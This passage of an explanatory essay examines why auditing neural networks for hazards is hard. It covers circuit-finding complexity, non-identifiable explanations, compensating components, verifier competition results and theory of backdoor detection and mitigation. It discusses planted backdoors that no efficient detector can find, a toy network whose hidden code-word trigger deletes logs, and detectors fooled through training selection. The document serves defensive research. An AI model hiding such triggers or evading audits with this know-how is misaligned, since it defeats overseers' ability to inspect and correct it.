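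Parsimonious reductions extend this result to circuits. The first step converts a 3SAT formula into a graph with seven vertices per clause, one for each assignment to the clause's three variables that satisfies it. Edges join vertices from different clauses if their assignments agree on any shared variables. If the formula has m clauses, each solution corresponds to exactly one clique of m vertices, and each such clique corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit within the size limit. Even if an auditor knows that only one sufficient circuit fits the limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it in every network unless NP = RP.

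## When many circuits explain the same behaviour

Adolfi and colleagues point out that when many circuits can produce a behaviour, a heuristic search is more likely to find one of them. They also point out that the circuits it misses are competing explanations of the same behaviour, so the auditor needs a reason to prefer the one the search found.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. If we can measure only the sum of two numbers, and it is 7, the numbers are not identifiable, because 2 and 5 fit as well as 3 and 4, and measuring the sum again won't help. In an audit, non-identifiability means that several different explanations satisfy the chosen criteria equally well.

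### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. They defined an explanation as an algorithm together with its location in the network. They tested two approaches that researchers use. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret its neurons, and the other is to start with a candidate algorithm and search for neurons that carry it out.

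Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which they trained to compute exclusive or (XOR). They ran every possible circuit alone and found 85 that computed XOR without error. The number is high partly because a circuit can leave out single connections as well as neurons. If circuits could leave out only neurons, there would be just 49 candidates with at least one neuron in each hidden layer. Some of the 85 may also contain others, because the count isn't limited to minimal circuits. But more test inputs would hardly narrow the choice, because XOR has only four possible input pairs, apart from the added noise.

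For each of the 85 circuits, the researchers then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. With a cut-off at ½ the neuron computes "or", and with a cut-off at 1½ it computes "and". Both readings fit the activations perfectly, and such choices multiply from neuron to neuron. The circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25, but 85 × 535.8 is 45,543.)

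Starting from an algorithm allows a stricter test, because the researcher intervenes on the network. The researcher takes the neurons that supposedly hold a variable of the algorithm, replaces their activations with those from a second input, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. The test's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways to map them onto it with a perfect score.

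Of 56 formulas tested in another XOR network of the same shape, four passed, in a total of 12 placements. One of the four was "not both, and at least one". The same neuron always held "not both", but two different neurons each passed as the location of "at least one". A second formula, "not (both or neither)", passed in the same neurons. Its parts are the negations of the first formula's parts, so counting it separately exaggerates the number of rival explanations. The uncertainty about which neuron holds "at least one" is more serious, because an auditor who wanted to intervene would have to choose between the two.

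Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and less than 2% had exactly one algorithm placement. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

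Changing the training didn't solve the problem. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

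Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and listed the circuits in its last few layers, finding 3,209. They conclude that the full network has at least as many, provided that its earlier layers contain a valid circuit. That condition always holds, because the earlier layers as a whole are a sufficient circuit for their own computation.

### Circuits found in language models

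Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, so the evidence about language models comes from comparing the results of different searches. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits both perform a task nearly as well as the full model but share few connections. The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

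Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this overlap in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the circuit search on each sample. The average overlap was 0.561, below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for a stable circuit. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On a task that involved completing a year so that it came after another year in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts.

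Circuits that fail on a fifth of prompts are rough approximations, so this is weaker evidence than 85 perfect circuits for XOR. The researchers write that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since some of the instability may come from small samples or inexact scoring. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) supports this caution by showing that, with a more principled way of scoring connections, circuits found on resampled datasets overlapped at least about as much as with the standard method, and often more.

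Even with better scoring, circuits still depended on phrasing. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used two sets of circuits with almost no overlap to make verbs agree with their subjects, depending on the sentence template. In their variance study, Méloux and colleagues found a high average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase this task. They also compared circuits for whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on variants of the same task and found that each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs.

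If a model handles two phrasings with different mechanisms, each circuit may be the only correct explanation for its own phrasing, so differences of this kind do not necessarily imply non-identifiability. The auditor's mistake would be to assume that a circuit found for one phrasing explains the behaviour for all phrasings.

According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of single neurons are fairly specific to a task but vary a lot within it. Circuits made of larger components (attention heads and whole multi-layer perceptron blocks) are more consistent, but even circuits for unrelated tasks share most of these components. An auditor who chooses large components to get a stable answer may therefore learn little about the particular hazard.

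### Compensation after ablation

When an auditor ablates one circuit, another may take over. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. If John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, contribute much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and this preference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight at their original outputs reduced the preference by a further 0.57.

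A backup can be invisible until the main circuit fails. Consider a network with an input x of 0 or 1 and three hidden neurons:

- A = relu(x)
- b = relu(x − A)
- n = relu(−x)
- output = step(A + b + n − 1)

While A works, b and n are inactive on every input, and deleting either one doesn't change the output. Deleting A doesn't change the output either, because b becomes active and replaces it. Neuron n never affects the output. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish a backup like b from a useless component like n.

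Their method, CoAx, ablates each component once with the main circuit present and once with it removed, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. In the example, deleting b changes the output only when the main circuit is removed, while deleting n has no effect in either case. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. It needs only about two evaluations per head, but the auditor must already know the main circuit. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that had a similar effect on performance, the ranking no longer picked out the backups. A backup with its own backup would require another round.

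Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They argue that components which seem to compensate are counterweights, which respond to the main signal all the time. In their account, a component's contribution to the output is

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in normal operation, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. The component is a counterweight if γ is negative. With own = 3 and γ = −2, it contributes 1 normally and 3 once the signal is gone. A researcher who saw only these two values might conclude that a backup had switched on.

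Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half the effect. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably to changes in the strength of this signal, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at intermediate strengths well. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

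The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads responded more strongly as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual response. In the small example, b is both a perfectly dormant backup and a counterweight, because weakening A from 1 to ½ raises b from 0 to ½. An auditor could therefore find b by weakening A slightly. This would not work if b were relu(x − 2A), which stays at 0 until A falls below ½. On either account, ablating one component at a time can make an important component look unimportant.

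### Showing a behaviour and removing it

An auditor who only wants to show that a network can produce a dangerous output needs to find just one sufficient circuit, and any will do, so redundancy makes the task easier.

Removing the behaviour is harder. In a post about standards for judging circuits, Niels and Iván give an example in which a task requires component A and either B₁ or B₂, and B₁ normally suppresses B₂. The circuits {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} are both sufficient and minimal, but if the auditor deletes only B₁, B₂ becomes active and the network can still do the task. To disable the task, the auditor has to delete either A or both B₁ and B₂. Under one common standard, a circuit is complete only if it responds to deletions of its parts as the whole network does, so a complete circuit here must include all three components. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against requiring backups.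 There is a strong case for requiring them when the auditor wants to remove a behaviour.

Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Their formal definition allows any neuron, including the output neuron, which is always a trivial answer because it belongs to every circuit. The problem is interesting only if the auditor must choose hidden neurons, a restriction their hardness proof tacitly relies on.

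Suppose a behaviour can run through any of five circuits, each with four hidden neurons that belong to no other circuit. A smallest necessary circuit consists of five neurons, one from each circuit, and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to choose them. An auditor who finds one of the five circuits and deletes all four of its neurons leaves the behaviour intact. Testing all 6,195 possible deletions of one to four neurons would give the same result, which would suggest that the behaviour doesn't depend on any of these neurons. If the auditor deleted five of the 20 at random, the chance of disabling the behaviour would be about 6.6%.

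With separate circuits, the auditor can find a circuit, delete one of its neurons and repeat until the behaviour stops. Overlapping circuits make the choice of neurons harder. An example is the network built from the four-vertex graph with edges 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4, with its output neuron changed so that one active edge neuron is enough to activate it. Each edge neuron then forms a sufficient circuit with its two vertex neurons. Deleting vertex neurons 1 and 3 breaks all four circuits. An auditor who starts with edge 3-4 and deletes vertex neuron 4 will need two more deletions to break the three circuits in the triangle, making three in total.

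Finding the smallest necessary circuit in such networks means finding the smallest vertex cover, so it is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues use the more general hitting set problem to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest circuit within a constant factor unless P = NP. If adding neurons never breaks a sufficient circuit, minimal circuits are easy to find, but an auditor can still get only a weaker guarantee. The auditor repeatedly finds a minimal circuit and deletes all its hidden neurons until the behaviour stops. Any necessary circuit must contain at least one neuron from each circuit found, so if none has more than s hidden neurons, the auditor deletes at most s times as many as necessary. In the example with five circuits, the auditor deletes 20 neurons instead of five.

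The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because it asks whether there is a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Nobody has shown that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If adding neurons never breaks a sufficient circuit, an auditor can check a proposed set with one run, by deleting those neurons and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

In general, one run is not enough to show that a set of neurons is a necessary circuit. A set is a necessary circuit exactly when no further deletion can restore the behaviour after the set is gone, although retraining still might. Take the earlier network with output step(P + Q − S − 1), where P, Q and S each output 1. Deleting P stops the behaviour, but P is not a necessary circuit, because Q alone is sufficient. If a developer later deletes S to make the network smaller, the behaviour returns. If the auditor has deleted both P and Q, deleting S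 can't restore it.

Checking whether a circuit is necessary can be as hard as checking whether it is minimal. In the earlier network, the hidden neurons contribute 3, 5, −8 and 6 to a total that has to stay at 6. The neuron contributing 6 is a necessary circuit only if no combination of the other three adds up to 6. This check is co-NP-complete for networks with many neurons and large contributions.

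### Does the auditor need the right explanation?

Some auditors want to know what the mechanism is, perhaps to judge whether it is dangerous or to predict what it will do in new situations. They have to choose among circuits, and researchers disagree about whether there has to be a single right choice.

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Discussing their XOR results, Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute over a popular method. Critics objected that the method might activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied in part that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

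The opposing view is that an auditor who draws conclusions about untested inputs needs the explanation that is true of the network, and that simplicity alone is a poor way to find it. Méloux and colleagues question why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify each part it leaves out.

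We can test both views on the toy network that deletes its logs. Neuron A responds to the code word and date together, and neuron B to the administrator's signature. Suppose the auditor has tested only two requests, one with all three features (1, 1, 1) and one with none (0, 0, 0).

| Request | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), tested | Deletes logs | Deletes logs | Deletes logs |
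| (0, 0, 0), tested | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| (1, 1, 0), untested | Deletes logs | Deletes logs | Does nothing |
| (0, 0, 1), untested | Deletes logs | Does nothing | Deletes logs |

Both circuits predict the test results perfectly. The circuit with B looks like a legitimate administrator command, while the circuit with A looks like a backdoor. An auditor who wants to stop all log deletion can remove both neurons without choosing between the circuits, which supports the pragmatic view.

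But the auditor may want to keep the administrator's command and remove only the backdoor. Deleting A does this, while deleting B leaves a system that ignores administrators and obeys the code word. The two repaired systems behave identically on both tests, so being able to predict and control behaviour on the tested inputs doesn't show which repair is safe.

A pragmatist could require explanations to predict and control the network on every input that matters, which would bring the two sides much closer. The auditor doesn't need a unique explanation, but any remaining rivals must agree about untested inputs and about the effects of any intervention the auditor plans. This agreement has to hold across all the relevant inputs, and checking that two circuits give the same output on every input is co-NP-complete. A verifier can still help by looking for an input on which the circuits differ.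 Here it might return (1, 1, 0), and running the full network on that request would show that the circuit with B is incomplete. Running it on (0, 0, 1) would show the same for the circuit with A.

Verifiers can't yet do this for large language models, where differences on untested inputs have practical consequences. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how gemma-2-2b adds two numbers of up to eight digits. The connections that mattered most when the first number was longer differed from those that mattered most when the second was longer. Accuracy also differed when the two lengths were swapped, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. The link between the connections and accuracy is a correlation, and all the problem types shared important components. Still, an auditor who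 tested only one order would have misjudged the model's ability on the other.

Interventions can also fail on new inputs. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it in another to make the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

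## Whether trained networks are as hard as the worst case

The hardness proofs all use specially constructed networks. In the clique network, every weight is 1, and the output bias is set so that a difference of one edge can change the answer. Networks used in practice are instead trained from random weights through many small changes that reduce errors on data, and they may be much easier to audit. An auditor only needs an algorithm that works on the network being audited, even if it fails on others. SAT is also hard in the worst case, but solvers handle huge industrial formulas by exploiting the formulas' structure.

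A developer can also choose an architecture and a training method that make audits easier, and can discard a model that the auditor fails to verify, whereas the networks in hardness proofs are designed to be hard to audit. On this view, the theorems are true but matter little in practice. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems but is fast on nearly all real ones.

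The objection needs evidence, however. SAT solvers do well on formulas that describe computer chips but still fail on formulas that encode the breaking of a modern cipher. Whether trained networks are more like the first group or the second is an empirical question, and the artificial look of the networks in the proofs doesn't answer it. A theorem about typical trained networks would need a precise description of what training produces, and nobody has a good enough one. The available evidence comes from adding noise to hard networks and from timing verifiers on trained ones.

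### Hard networks survive small random changes

Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis to explain the speed of the simplex method. An adversary chooses a problem, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. The simplex method is fast on average once the noise is added, however contrived the original problem. If networks were hard to verify only because of exact relationships among their weights, adding noise to the weights should make them easy to verify too.

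Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that no verifier that always answers correctly can run in expected polynomial time on every network after small random noise is added to the network's weights and biases, unless BPP contains all of NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most one third. NP ⊆ BPP is equivalent to NP = RP, so this hardness result rests on the same assumption as the hardness of approximate counting, namely that NP ≠ RP.

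The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable p becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not p" has the value 1 − p. Each clause gets four hidden neurons. Three of them compute relu(value − ½), one for each term in the clause, and the network adds ⅔ of each result to its output. The fourth computes relu(average of the three values − ⅓), and the network subtracts this result from its output.

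| True terms in the clause | Added by the three term neurons | Subtracted by the fourth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Every true clause contributes exactly ⅓, however many of its terms are true. Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so inputs between 0 and 1 can't exceed the best output from 0s and 1s. If every variable is ½, for example, each clause contributes −⅙.

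For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the largest possible output is 2,000 if some assignment makes every clause true. An ordinary hardness proof would compare this with the case where every assignment fails at least one clause, which may lower the maximum by only ⅓. Noise in the network's weights and biases, of which there are up to 84,004, could easily hide that difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which every assignment satisfies at most 90% of the clauses. The maximum is now either 2,000 or at most 1,800, and the verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 1,900.

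The noise on each weight and bias has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The combined noise moves the output by at most about 54 on average, and the answer can change only if the output moves by at least 100. The probability that the answer changes is at most e⁻⁷⁵⁰. The total effect of the noise and the movement needed to change the answer both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same noise level works for networks of every size.

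The objection is partly right about ordinary proofs, because the noise they tolerate can shrink as the network grows. Soltanalian measured this on networks of up to 128 small blocks. When only one block carried the difference between the two answers, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time fell from about 0.0012 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128. When every block carried a share of the difference, that noise level stayed at about 0.0011.

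The theorem covers networks with weights between −1 and 1 and at most three connections into each hidden neuron. The noise model adds independent Gaussian noise only to the weights of existing connections, then rounds the noisy weights and clips them to the range from −2 to 2. If it also created a connection from every input to every hidden neuron, this proof would work only if the noise shrank as the number of inputs grew.

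The theorem shows that adding a little noise to contrived hard networks does not make them easy, but training may never produce networks close to them. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and notes that networks may still be easy if they have few inputs, few undecided ReLUs, or comfortable safety margins from training.

### What verifiers can do now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a July 2026 contest among 13 verifiers. Each test consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged 141 seconds in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in that track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the tests came from a single benchmark with very small networks. Without that benchmark,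 α,β-CROWN settled 91%.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence keeps its class | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys safety rules | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Random 3SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | The formula has no solution | About 100 s | 100 of 100 |
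| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny pixel changes keep the class | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels keep the class | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

These results support the objection to some extent. Exhaustive search would be infeasible on a network with millions of neurons, yet the winner settled most tests in minutes. It also solved all the networks built from SAT formulas, half of which had no solution. But those formulas had at most 100 variables, and SAT solvers also handle random formulas of that size easily. A hardness theorem describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so easy small cases don't contradict it.

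Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every test on VGG16 but only 62% of the tests on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the transformer benchmark excludes cases that a simple method could prove and cases in which an attack found a counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, but its score is hard to interpret. The judges counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, and a benchmark with hardly any known counterexamples is unlikely to reveal when a tool wrongly reports "safe".

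Most of the image tests concern only small changes to one picture, which leave relatively few ReLUs undecided. Some of the other tests cover every possible input, including a group of 12 that check safety conditions for control systems over their whole range of states. The winner settled all 12, but these networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, so theory also predicts that auditing them is feasible.

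Training a network to be verifiable makes it easier to verify, but developers may have to trade some accuracy for verifiability. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards provable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. But the classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-10) were right on only 57% to 85% of unaltered images, whereas ordinary training exceeds 95%. Widening one of these networks raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but also raised the share of cases that ran out of time from 6.6% to 14.3%.

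Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. One benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs. For instance, a neuron whose sum z always lies between 0 and 2 passes z on, and a verifier can treat it as decided. But z also equals relu(z − 1) − relu(1 − z) + 1, and both ReLUs in this formula are undecided. The winner still settled all 120 tests, with three times the usual time limit for the rewritten networks. The weaker tools did much worse, and four settled fewer than half.

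Verifiers are also improving. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tests, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. AI-written verifiers may therefore improve faster than verifiers did in the competition's earlier years.

Current language models are still far beyond what these verifiers can handle. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the largest network in the transformer benchmark. The benchmark's designers also made its transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. An audit of a language model would also need to prove broader claims, covering every prompt rather than small changes to one. Searching for a circuit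 multiplies the computation, since each deletion needs its own proof. The certified searches by Hadad and colleagues took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit even on small classifiers.

The competition therefore shows that many trained networks are much easier to verify than the worst case for narrow claims, and for broad claims when the network has few inputs. It provides no evidence about broad claims on large language models, and it tests claims about outputs rather than circuits. A developer could reasonably expect verifiers to keep improving, but these results do not show that verifiers will be able to handle large language models.

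### Why a failed search proves little

There is no competition with known answers for circuits, so the debate relies on how well heuristics have performed. Their record is mixed. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is consistent with worst-case hardness, since one would expect mixed results if the underlying problems were hard.

We would also expect them if the problems were easy and the heuristics were poor. In the network with 500 cancelling pairs of neurons, greedy deletion keeps all 1,001 hidden components, although one is enough. A search that also tried deleting two components at a time would find a removable pair after at most 500,500 tests, and repeating this search would lead to the smallest circuit.

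The verification competition provides a similar, larger example. Kaulen entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple as a baseline, and it left 1,822 tests in the main track unsettled. α,β-CROWN left only 209 unsettled, so it settled at least 1,613 of the tests that SuperSimple could not, within the same time limit. Judging the difficulty of these networks by SuperSimple's results would therefore greatly overestimate it.

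Heuristics for finding circuits can also fail for reasons unrelated to computational hardness. The dataset may be too small, the score may measure importance badly, or the model may use different mechanisms for inputs that the researcher has grouped together. When Wu and colleagues improved the scoring, the circuits they found often became more stable across resampled data, so intractability was not the only cause of the instability.

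Exact methods would provide better evidence. If the time they needed to find the smallest circuits in trained networks grew exponentially with network size, even as the methods improved, that would suggest the problem is intrinsically hard. The few exact results suggest otherwise, though only for small networks. In some of Hadad and colleagues' experiments, greedy deletion found circuits as small as the calculated lower bound. The record of circuit-finding heuristics is so far only weak evidence for either view.

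### Accidental and hidden hazards

The argument from typical networks assumes that nobody has deliberately made the network hard to audit. This is plausible for a hazard that arises as a by-product of training, such as a shortcut that works on the training data but causes dangerous behavior elsewhere. Such a hazard may still happen to be hard to find, because it is rare or spread over many neurons. An auditor can learn from experience with similar models which methods tend to work.

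An attacker who hides a hazard can choose the network after studying the auditor's methods. If a detector works on 99% of networks, the attacker can look for one of the remaining 1%. A detector's success rate on ordinary models is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against this attacker, and the worst case is the relevant one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the network's weights.

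Wurm points out that neither the cryptographic result nor the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of trigger detection implies the other. The cryptographic result rules out every efficient detector for one kind of planted backdoor. The general problem of trigger detection may still have many easy cases, because completeness concerns only the hardest ones.

Some hazards fall between the two groups. A developer might run a detector during training and keep adjusting the model until the detector finds nothing. The adjustments may remove the hazard, or they may favour versions of it that the detector misses. Although nobody intended to hide anything, the process has selected against detection, so the detector's record on other models would no longer be a reliable guide to how well it works on this one.

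### Defending a model one input at a time

An auditor who can't prove that a network has no trigger may still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. This is a weaker task, because the defender has a particular input to examine and doesn't have to search for one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as a game about a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all the functions that networks of a certain shape can compute:

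1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to decide which.

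The class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability whatever the attacker does. The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on random inputs.

The attacker can only use an f* that belongs to the class. Suppose the inputs are evenly spread numbers between 0 and 1, and the class consists of cut-off rules that output 1 above some point and 0 below it. To change the output on x*, the attacker has to move the cut-off past x*, which changes the output on everything in between. If ε is 0.001, the attacker can do this only when x* lies within 0.001 of the original cut-off, which happens for at most 0.2% of triggers. At the other extreme, the class might contain every possible function on 1,000 inputs. With the same ε, the attacker can then flip the output on x* alone, and the resulting function looks no more unusual than the original.

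The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension distinguishes these cases. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, and the class of all functions on 1,000 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,000. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, or ½ if that is larger. A class is therefore defendable only if ε is much smaller than one divided by its VC dimension.

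The defence uses a learning algorithm to predict what the suspect function should output on the input in question. The algorithm learns from the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. For a class with VC dimension 100 and a backdoor that alters one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs are enough to limit the defender's probability of losing to about 0.15%.

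This defence works best against the rare triggers that are hardest to find by testing, because a function that departs from its usual pattern on very few inputs has to be unusual for its class. But the guarantee's conditions are hard to meet for large networks. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so for a trillion weights the backdoor would have to alter far fewer than one input in a trillion, and the defender would need samples of more than a trillion inputs.

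The trigger must be drawn at random, and only after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same. For example, an attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and 0 everywhere else, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The backdoor would then just remove the original function's unusual output on x*, and the defender would see the same kind of function and input in both cases. Real attackers often choose their triggers, so the theorem describes a more favourable situation than many defenders face.

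### Defence and learnability

The learning algorithm behind the general theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender wins with high probability whenever ε is small enough. They compare this with efficient PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all inputs.

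Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm in the voting method. The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. A class of functions read from such a table is impossible to learn efficiently, but any two functions in it differ on about half of all inputs. An attacker who can change the output on only a few inputs therefore has no other function to switch to, so the defender has nothing to detect.

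Decision trees provide a more natural example of a defence that is faster than learning. A tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a backdoor that alters at most one input in 2⁴⁰:

- A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.
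- Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Reaching both leaves fixes at most a + b bits, so at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ reaches both, and the output changes on all of those inputs. It follows that a + b is at least 40.
- The trigger almost always has a below 20, since it is a random input. Then b is above 20.

A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 20 or more is therefore correct about 99.9% of the time, and needs to run the tree only once. Like a mechanistic audit, this defence uses the internal path the function took to its output, and it doesn't have to relearn the function.

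Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, meaning that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin against the best attacker. Since ReLU networks can simulate Boolean circuits, the same is true of polynomial-size networks as a class. The networks that training produces may form a smaller class that is defendable, but nobody has shown this. It is not even known whether Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

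### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can neither find nor recognise a trigger may still be able to make it useless. Christiano and colleagues describe two results of this kind. In the first, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show how to turn a backdoored model into one without a backdoor when the trigger is a small change to the input. Their method resembles randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the outputs. The method requires the model to be smooth, meaning that small changes to an input normally have little effect on the output.

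In the second, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan treat the suspect model as a black box. In local mitigation, the defender must produce a label for each input, and the labels must be accurate on average whether or not the model has a backdoor. They achieve this efficiently when the correct function is close to a linear function or a polynomial. In global mitigation, the defender produces a complete clean model instead. They achieve this for Fourier-heavy functions, which depend mainly on a few simple wave-like components.

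Self-correction, an older technique, can let a defender avoid a trigger without knowing what it is. Suppose the correct function g adds up certain input bits and returns 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Then, for any inputs x and r, g(x) is 1 exactly when g(x ⊕ r) and g(r) differ, where x ⊕ r flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1. To evaluate x, the defender picks r at random, runs the suspect model on x ⊕ r and on r, and compares the two outputs. Each of these inputs is uniformly random on its own, even if x is the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the comparison is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over three independent choices of r is wrong at most about 0.12% of the time.

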